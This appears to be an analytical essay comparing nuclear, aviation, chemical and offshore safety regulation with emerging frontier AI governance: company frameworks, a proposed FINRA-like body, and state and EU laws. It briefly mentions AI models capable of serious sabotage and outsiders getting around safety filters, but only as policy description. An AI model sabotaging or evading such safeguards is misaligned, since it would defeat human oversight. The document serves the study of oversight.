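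INPO's main tool is the *peer evaluation*. Roughly every two years, a team of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant. They watch shift changes, follow maintenance crews on jobs and observe how managers handle problems, then compare what they saw with INPO's written objectives. The team judges the plant against the best in the industry, which is a harder but vaguer standard than the licence compliance that NRC inspectors mostly check.

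The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 but does not publish the rating. Rees describes a closed annual meeting where INPO's president showed the chief executives each company's result by name. Executives who could have dismissed a fine as a business expense found it much harder to have their peers see a bad rating.

The ratings also affect the premiums that plants pay to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together. Most reactor owners buy from it the cover that the NRC requires against the cost of stabilising and cleaning up a damaged plant. The insurer requires INPO membership, so a utility that left INPO would struggle to meet a condition of its licence, even though membership is nominally voluntary.

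The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was INPO's hardest case in its first decade. INPO criticised the plant's management repeatedly during the 1980s, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. In early 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, told Philadelphia Electric's board that the problem was corporate management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

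Supporters can rightly point out that no NRC order would have removed those executives, and critics can rightly answer that years of confidential criticism achieved little until the NRC closed the plant. Rees himself thought INPO depended on the NRC's authority. INPO could tell a stubborn member that if it ignored the advice, it would have to deal with the NRC.

American plants became much more reliable. James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had gone from seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same period and operators gained experience. INPO's evaluators and the NRC's inspectors also missed damage at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches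 of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

Confidentiality also had a drawback. Plant staff will admit more to a visiting engineer if their words won't appear in a newspaper, but the public then has to trust a system it cannot examine. A campaign group sued the NRC to obtain reports that INPO had shared with it, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency keep them secret.

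### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

In aviation, by contrast, the regulator is part of the industry body. In 1997 a commission under Vice President Al Gore set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80% within ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to work out how to meet it. An FAA official and an industry representative co-chair the team.

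CAST's analysts studied past accidents, listed what could have prevented each one, and scored each fix by how much risk it would remove and how practical it was. Members then agreed on a common plan. A typical problem was a crew flying a working aircraft into a mountain in cloud. Older warning systems measured the distance to the ground directly below, which gave little notice of a steep slope ahead. Newer ones compared the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. Several large airlines had begun installing them voluntarily, and in 2000 the FAA required them on most turbine-powered passenger aircraft, giving existing aircraft until 2005 to comply.

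The FAA reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), new aircraft and regulations, and nobody can cleanly separate their contributions. With terrain warnings, for example, the industry helped to develop and test the idea, and a legal rule required the equipment at airlines that would not have bought it on their own.

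Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, drew eight lessons for AI from these two industries, four from each. Their central claim is that voluntary bodies can apply AI companies' expertise and resources to new risks without burdening the companies excessively. The bodies they had in mind were the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers founded, and a consortium around the US government's AI Safety Institute. Two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, so they evidently did not expect the companies to manage the risks alone.

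Simpson and colleagues chose aviation and nuclear power partly because industry groups had been key to improving safety there. These two successes can show how self-regulation works when it succeeds, but not how often it fails. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme has a more disputed record.

### Why didn't the peers protect each other?

An INPO evaluator from one utility has a reason to go easy on another utility's plant, because that utility's staff may soon be judging his own. The nuclear industry was unusually well protected against this, mostly by circumstances that INPO did not create.

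The Price-Anderson Act gave nuclear utilities a financial reason to police each other. If an accident causes more harm than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, up to a limit that now exceeds $150 million per reactor. Utilities in the 1980s also had local monopolies, so a company could help its neighbour run a better maintenance programme without losing customers.

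It also helped that INPO had only a few dozen members and that their plants were similar. An experienced operator from Ohio could recognise sloppy work in a Georgia control room. INPO's people could go almost anywhere in a plant and talk to almost anyone, so they did not have to rely on the owner's account. A regulator backed up this system, with its own inspectors on site and the power to shut the plant.

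Without the NRC and the insurer, INPO would have had little besides embarrassment to use against Philadelphia Electric, and embarrassment had not been enough. Peer pressure did have some effect, since the NRC did not have the staff or the mandate to teach good management. But the nuclear case supports self-regulation as an addition to a strong public regulator, and offers very little support for it as a replacement.

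### Inside a frontier safety framework

So far, AI companies have mostly written their rules separately. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 is a good one to examine because it is detailed and recent. It covers only catastrophic risks. As in other frameworks, the company names a dangerous ability, decides how it would recognise it, and commits to certain protections once a model has that ability.

Anthropic lists four *capability thresholds*. A model crosses the lower of the two for weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind. The other two cover models that have enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage, and models that can automate research.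 A company that writes its own policy also chooses which dangers it covers, and none of these four thresholds is about hacking, although hacking was the reason for the government's action against Fable 5.

The research threshold shows how hard such thresholds are to define. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably caused the overall pace of progress to double. Suppose developers ordinarily triple both their computing power and their efficiency in using it each year. Their effective computing then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. Doubling the pace would fit two years of growth into one, for an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Even with this figure, someone has to estimate the normal rate and judge how much of the increase was due to AI.

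To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic runs *evaluations*, tests of what the model can do and how it tends to behave. The company thinks nobody can yet specify these tests well, so its policy leaves them open and commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report gives the company's evidence and reasoning and explains why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Such a report is close to a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

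The *required safeguards* are firmest for the lower weapons threshold. They include filters that block dangerous answers, checks on users who receive exemptions, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. For more powerful models, Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that once research is automated, developers be able to protect their models even against well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself commits to complete ambitious research projects on security and to monitor its AI development closely. It will not promise to meet the higher standard alone, and in February 2026 it dropped an earlier commitment to pause.

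Anthropic's chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's directors. They need explicit approval from both only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already creating similar risks. An extra check is sensible here because every company in a race can make that argument.

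The policy requires outside review only when a model has crossed the research threshold and the published report leaves out important information, though the trust can ask for a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish criticism. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound, a gap similar to the one in the Buncefield audits.

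The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board decides whether to approve them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but nobody outside the company has to agree to it. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It responded partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. That may well be true, but a utility would need the NRC's approval to relax a condition of its licence.

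The frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 have the same basic structure but differ somewhat in what they cover and how the companies make decisions under them.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by models, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, loss of human control |
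| Thresholds | Four capability thresholds | "High" and "Critical" levels for each risk | "Critical capability levels" for each risk |
| Effect of crossing one | Company safeguards and a published risk analysis | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Security measures, and an internal safety case before release |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on advice from an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
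| If rivals do less | Higher industry-wide standard no longer binding on Anthropic alone | May adjust its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Warns that protections work fully only if others adopt them |

The last row is the best argument for an industry body. All three companies recognise that one developer's caution achieves less when others carry on. A standard that every developer had to meet would remove that excuse for being less cautious, as INPO did for utilities. Anthropic concludes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate.

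### The proposal for an AI version of FINRA

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join by law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA.

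Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money, since good staff and large-scale tests are expensive, and he wanted the board to include independent experts. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain levels would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from. At first, developers would voluntarily submit such models up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biological dangers and deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, which would be a form of licensing. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

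The idea drew support from people who agree on little else. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC. According to the Bloomberg story, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), officials had not decided how to fund the body or what it would test.

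FINRA's record is a reason for doubt. In 2021 it gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", and Kahn cites a consultancy's finding that it applied the label to no firm in the first year, though at least 13 seemed to qualify. The consultancy has an interest in the matter because it advises law firms that sue brokers. It is harder to dismiss a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Steele (2026) concludes from the history of finance that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

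### What the design would need

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote that a FINRA-style body could work if its founders got the details right, and they set six conditions. Two of the three had been the chief AI experts at the National Security Agency and at the US government's standards institute.

The most demanding requirement is that no AI company's money pay for writing the definition of "safe". Industry could pay for shared testing equipment, but organisations with a record of serving the public would run the tests. Proponents compare the alternative to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the firms whose products they rated. They also want companies to commit money and access to their models together for several years, including models used only internally,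 so that no company can quietly withdraw either.

Tests may reveal how to carry out an attack, so the proposal calls for rules on classified findings before any arise. It also calls for evaluation to become a stable profession, with restrictions on moving between the evaluators and the companies. Because the science is immature, the body should certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model at one point in time, and should admit that its early results are provisional. Allied governments and public-interest groups should have seats from the start.

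INPO would have failed the condition about money, because utilities paid for it. They also supplied many of its evaluators, yet it was still strict. A utility gained almost nothing from a lenient rating of another utility's plant. AI companies, however, compete for the same customers, and each would gain from a standard that suited its own models. Nguyen and colleagues are therefore right to ask for more separation than the nuclear industry needed.

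The conditions on access seem to me even more important than the one on funding.

Even an evaluator with neutral funding learns little if the company decides which models the evaluator may see, and companies currently grant access one release at a time.

### What became of the plan

The administration drafted an executive order to create the body, but the effort then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. 李's Chinese-language article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* links this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

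*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body that the three companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The reports did not explain how it would enforce any of this. According to 李, the working group had not agreed on whether the body should test models itself, and did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments.

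INPO's system depended on every nuclear utility being a member. If some AI developers were not members of a similar body, an accident with a non-member's model could still lead the government to crack down on all the companies, but the members would have no way to inspect that developer beforehand.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a broader agreement with the White House. It calls for internal controls, outside audits and review by an independent committee of each company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

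The agreement gained deadlines in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company promised to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim for a first compliance review by its board committee. Meta and Nvidia's participation is progress, given their opposition in the summer. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

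They also have no equivalent of the NRC behind them. The government's AI testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has no general power to stop a release, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Gadinis sees political control of this kind as the reason to keep standard-setting out of government. He prefers the example of international accounting standards, which an industry club wrote until the SEC refused to recognise them without reform. In 2001 a full-time board replaced the club, and its members had to give up their ties to firms.

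His example is a good one, but the accountants reformed because a public authority could withhold something they wanted. The AI companies' auditors will start work without that pressure and without a common standard to audit against.

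## The case for laws that make companies write their own rules

Voluntary industry bodies have plenty of expertise but little power over a company that ignores them. Supporters of management-based regulation want the law to provide that power without requiring officials to write detailed technical rules. A company's engineers still choose its controls, but the law requires the company to have them, and a regulator can punish it for ignoring them.

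### When officials cannot write the rule themselves

Coglianese and Lazer set out the theory in 2003 by dividing a company's work into planning, acting and producing results. A law can require a plan, an action or a result. They asked which approach would achieve a given benefit at the lowest total cost, including both the company's costs and the government's costs of research and inspection.

Requiring a particular action works well where companies resemble each other and their technology is stable, because officials have to find the right action only once. Setting a result works well where officials can measure it cheaply, as when an inspector samples the water below a factory's drain. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where neither condition holds, as with chemical accidents. In 2003, one American rule on such accidents covered more than 25,000 sites and another more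 than 15,000, ranging from oil refineries to sewage works. No laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely, and a plant that has gone 30 years without an explosion may just have been lucky.

Coglianese and Lazer also argued that companies do not look hard enough for their own problems. Suppose a study has a 10% chance of finding an improvement that would save the company $1 million. The study is worth 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000 to the company, so if it costs $150,000, the company will not pay for it unless a law requires it to, even if the improvement would also protect the neighbours.

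Requiring companies to plan is sometimes enough to get them to act. Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, but does not require them to carry it out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. Most of those projects made economic sense for the company. Protection against a rare disaster seldom pays for itself. Coglianese and Lazer thought that regulators would usually have to enforce both the planning and the follow-through.

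### Bhopal and the American chemical rules

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a very toxic liquid used to make pesticides, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction heated the tank and drove about 40 tonnes of gas into the surrounding neighbourhoods. More than 2,000 people died, and many later estimates are several times higher. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the tank cool, but managers had shut it down. The flare for burning escaping gas was out of service for a repair, and the scrubber for neutralising the gas could not neutralise so much. The plant would still have complied with a rule that only required it to have all three devices.

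In 1990 the US Congress told two agencies to regulate sites that handle hazardous chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which was concerned with people outside the sites, issued its Risk Management Program in 1996. Both rules apply to sites that hold more than a set amount of a listed chemical. For chlorine, the amount is 1,500 pounds under OSHA's rule and 2,500 under the EPA's. The agencies coordinated their requirements so that a company could meet both with one management system.

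The company starts with a *hazard analysis*. A team that includes someone who knows the process goes through it piece by piece, asking, for example, what would happen if the flow in a pipe stopped or reversed. For each problem, it records the likely consequences and the existing protections, and decides whether the process needs more. The company must update the analysis at least every five years.

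The company then writes *operating procedures* based on the analysis. The EPA's version of the rule lists what the procedures must cover, including start-up, emergency shutdown, and the consequences of operating outside normal limits. The company must train its operators in these procedures, and under OSHA's rule it must certify every year that the procedures are still accurate.

*Management of change* keeps the analysis from going out of date. Before altering equipment, chemicals or procedures, the company must record the reason for the change and its effect on safety, then update the instructions and tell the workers. Replacing a part with an identical one does not count as a change.

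The company must audit its own compliance every three years and have an emergency plan. The EPA also requires it to estimate how far the gas from a worst-case release would travel and to file a summary of its programme. Neither agency has to approve the company's analysis before the plant runs. EPA inspectors can arrive unannounced and check whether the plan meets the rule and whether the company is following the plan.

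OSHA's standard is still largely the 1992 text, while the EPA's has changed with the party in power. After an explosion at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, killed 15 people in 2013, the Obama administration added new requirements, most of which the first Trump administration removed in 2019. In 2024 the Biden administration restored many of them and added others, requiring refineries and chemical plants to study safer alternatives to their processes, and companies that had an accident to hire an outside auditor. The EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider these additions. The dispute has mostly been about how much officials should prescribe on top of the company's own plan. Each administration has kept the requirement to have a plan, and Coglianese and Lazer reported that both industry and unions supported it.

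### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

British offshore regulators went further than the American agencies by making companies argue that their installations were safe before operating them. The reform followed a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 the night shift started an out-of-service pump. The day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate, which leaked. The night shift did not know about the permit recording that the valve was missing. The leaking gas exploded, and the fire burst the gas pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms. The disaster killed 167 people, many from smoke in the living quarters as they waited for helicopters that could not land.

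A government inspector had visited in June 1988 without finding the faults in the permit system. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, thought many existing regulations imposed particular solutions when they should have set objectives. His 1990 report recommended that every operator submit a *safety case* for its installation. He also wanted the HSE to take over safety regulation from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for promoting oil production.

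Regulations in 1992 put the recommendation into effect. The operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, that its management system is adequate, and that it has controlled the risks. The HSE must accept the case before the platform can operate, and the operator then has a legal duty to follow it. The company therefore writes its own rules, but the regulator can veto them. The American chemical rules give regulators no such veto.

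### A small safety case

Suppose an operator plans a platform for a crew of 100, with a gas pipeline like the ones that burst at Piper Alpha. One part of its safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The crew can shelter in the living quarters until a pipeline fire burns out. |
| Argument | A valve on the seabed will cut off the gas, so the fire will last at most 30 minutes. The quarters can withstand it for 60 minutes. |
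| Evidence | Records of the valve closing in tests, a calculation of the gas left above it, a furnace test of the walls and a smoke test of the quarters |

An assessor can challenge any link between these parts. If staff tested the valve only at low pressure, nobody knows whether it would close at full pressure, and the 30-minute figure is unsupported. Applying the same method to the switch at Buncefield would have meant asking what had to be true for it to work, which could have led someone to check the padlock.

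Even a sound argument of this kind isn't enough in British law, because the operator must also reduce the risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable*. The test comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A company can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so a precaution that costs somewhat more than its expected benefit may still be compulsory.

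Suppose engineers expect a pipeline fire once in 10,000 years and estimate that it would kill 50 people without the seabed valve and 10 with it. The valve would save 40 × 1/10,000 = 0.004 lives a year, or 0.1 over a platform life of 25 years. The British government values a life at roughly £2 million, which makes the benefit £200,000. If the valve costs £600,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But a cost three times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate when a single fire could kill dozens of people, so the operator would probably have to fit the valve.

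The operator could also house the crew on a separate platform, which might save the remaining 10 people. The benefit would be 10 × 1/10,000 × 25 × £2 million = £50,000. The separate platform would cost £40 million, 800 times the benefit, so the operator could reasonably refuse.

The result depends heavily on the estimated frequency of fires. If the true figure is once in 1,000 years, the valve is worth £2 million and would pass even the ordinary test. The company supplies that estimate and saves money if it is low, so an assessor must be able to challenge it. Manufacturers' estimates can be far wrong, as Boeing's was for the 787's batteries.

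AI developers can already use the first part of the method. A developer might claim that a model will not help a novice make a biological weapon, argue that its filters block the necessary answers, and cite the results of outsiders' attempts to get past them as evidence. The reasonably practicable test is much harder to apply because it requires an estimate of how often a catastrophe would happen, and developers have no long record of similar models to base one on.

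### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains that it covers anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. The law addresses *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

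SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, uses industry standards and outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and governs its internal use of them. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. The law does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

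Other parts of the law are more specific. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous channel to raise concerns, and the law forbids retaliation against employees who report serious risks.

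Most unusually, California can penalise large AI developers for breaking rules they wrote themselves. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that does not comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. At Buncefield, ignoring the Loss Control Manual from Total's head office was not an offence in itself, but a large AI developer that ignored a rule in its published framework could now be breaking Californian law.

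A company can respond by being careful about what it puts in the framework the law requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so a promise that appears only in that policy may not be enforceable under SB 53. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

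New York and Illinois have followed the same model. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three laws have almost identical definitions, duties and enforcement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, makes the largest addition by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year.

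The approach has support well beyond the campaigners who pushed for these laws. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that lawmakers should begin by making companies disclose what they do, because detailed rules could not keep up with AI. OpenAI has endorsed the shared model as the basis for a national standard. Federal law could still override it, and KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge some state AI laws.

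*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators may lock in the wrong rule if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they lack by making companies disclose what they do and giving officials a way to check it. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs better means of evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. Several contributors to their report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state agency that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not all disinterested.

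### The European code

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on the developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when a developer trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to explain how developers could meet these duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

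That chapter also requires companies to write their own frameworks, but it gives them less freedom than SB 53 does. Every signatory's framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Signatories must also define in advance how much of each risk they would accept and explain why.

Before releasing a model, the signatory applies these criteria and sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. This report is close to a safety case, although the office does not have to accept it before the release. The signatory must normally also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find anyone qualified.

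| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company writes | A published framework | A published framework | A published framework | A framework, and a risk report for each model |
| Independent check | None required, but the framework must describe any use of outside evaluators | None required | Annual audit | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Official approval before release | No | No | No | No |

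These laws are part of what CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes as an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Its examples include bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The HSE can review a company's safety case for an offshore platform and refuse to accept it, but none of the four regimes in the table gives an official that power.

### Verifiers and registered auditors

California has begun to build a profession that could do some of this checking. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. The first, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates *independent verification organisations*, bodies the state designates because they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to carry out its duties under the law, including consulting working groups on standards and on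 the criteria for verifiers. Each verifier must then report to the agency and the legislature every year.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the registry must exist by 1 January 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), the law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

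Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The main incentive is that an audit may help the developer in court. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes an audit under SB 813 as relevant but not conclusive in a later lawsuit over harm. The original bill offered developers much more protection, because a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This could have led many companies to seek certification, but it would also have made a careless verifier much more dangerous to the public.

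The bill also originally included a state commission. As of July, the commission was to write two standards, one for minimum compliance and one for systems that substantially exceeded it (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). The legislature removed both the commission and its duty to write the standards on 24 August. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms, but accountants have detailed common standards to audit against. California has so far arranged to approve AI auditors before deciding what a safe system must look like.

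The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, objected on similar grounds before the bill passed. It argued that AI auditing was still immature and that SB 813 set few minimum qualifications for verifiers, who would not need any minimum experience or independent validation of their methods. The group also feared that companies would buy "voluntary" audits just to defend themselves in court. Its members have an interest in avoiding audits, but its point about qualifications is sound. OpenAI, a member of the group, supported both laws.

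The timetable is faster than the laws require. In an order on 18 September, Newsom told state agencies to speed up their work and asked for recommendations on making independent verification compulsory. Moses gives 1 May 2027 as the date for the criteria on verifiers.

### A leash, and when to shorten it

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum apply the 2003 theory to AI. Their "leash" would give developers room to explore, but they add that it protects nobody without active oversight.

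Frontier AI fits the theory, though in a different way from the chemical industry. It has perhaps a dozen leading developers building broadly similar models, rather than 15,000 dissimilar plants. But Coglianese and Lazer also counted an industry as varied if its technology changes quickly, even if its companies resemble each other, and frontier AI clearly meets that condition. Catastrophic safety is also hard to measure from outside. Coglianese and Lazer thought that reviewing every plan in advance would be too expensive where sites greatly outnumbered officials, but frontier AI has so few companies that a regulator with a few dozen specialists could read every safety framework in detail.

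*From Principles to Rules* recommends that governments begin mainly with broad duties and make them more specific as knowledge improves. Specific rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer to developers what is required, but they can go out of date and encourage developers to meet the wording of a rule rather than its purpose. Broad duties adapt better but create more uncertainty for developers and more work for the regulator. The choice can differ by practice. A government might set specific rules for protecting a model from theft while leaving open the methods for testing its abilities.

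The recommendation rests on seven assumptions. The first four are that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that developers have incentives that conflict with the public interest. The other three are that regulators have limited expertise and information, that they can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty. Anyone who rejects these assumptions has a reason to prefer more specific rules from the start.

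The assumption about regulators' judgement matters most, because a broad duty means little if nobody can tell whether a company has met it. The proposal therefore pairs broad duties with close oversight and an urgent effort to build up the regulator. SB 53 adopts the flexibility but much less of the oversight. The Attorney General can sue a company for breaking its framework, but no Californian official is responsible for judging whether the framework was good enough.

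### Will companies write weak rules?

Coglianese and Lazer recognized that a company that must obey its own rules has a reason to write easy ones. The study discussed earlier had a 10% chance of saving the company $1 million. If it also had a 10% chance of revealing a hazard that the regulator would force the company to fix for $2 million, its expected value would fall from $100,000 to $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000. The company would then prefer not to do the study and, if required to do it, would have a reason to leave the hazard out of its report.

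Early experience with American food rules suggests that the danger is real. In the late 1990s the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to analyse and control their own contamination hazards. When officials reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations at 44, including incomplete hazard analyses at 42. The 47 plants were less than 1% of the total and may not have been typical. The department already had inspectors in every plant. They could check whether staff followed the plan, but most lacked the training to judge the plan itself.

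One remedy is for officials to approve the plan before the company can rely on it, as the HSE does offshore. Canada required this for fish processors, while the US Food and Drug Administration, which had far fewer resources, checked plans only during inspections. Approval makes it harder for companies to get away with a thin analysis, but it moves the system towards licensing, which can cause delays.

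Regulators can also add a few fixed requirements. The Department of Agriculture set limits for *Salmonella* alongside the plants' own plans, so that a plant with a good plan but contaminated meat would still fail. The four compulsory risks in the European code serve a similar purpose, although they specify only the subjects a company must cover, not the result it must achieve. Too many fixed requirements would remove the flexibility that justified the approach.

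Outside auditors can supply expertise that a regulator lacks, but an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, so officials have to check the auditor as well as the company. In its June 2026 policy proposals, which the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic tries to address this problem. An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would receive the unredacted risk report and access to the most capable models, then publish its own review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. But the developer would still choose the evaluator and presumably pay for the work.

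Penalties also have to be large enough to change a company's decision. The smallest company subject to SB 53's heaviest duties has revenue of about $500 million a year, or $42 million a month. If following its framework meant delaying a major product by a month, the company could easily lose more than $1 million, the maximum fine for a single violation. Further violations and bad publicity would add to the cost, but the fine alone is a weak reason to accept the delay. This comparison doesn't show whether enforcement has changed companies' behaviour so far, and SB 53 is less than a year old.

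Californian legislators are already considering closer supervision through a bill called the Assure Act, which would put third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. Auditors on site could see what a published framework leaves out, but being on site was not enough for the meat inspectors. The new auditors would also need enough expertise to judge the company's plan, and someone would need the authority to make the company change it.

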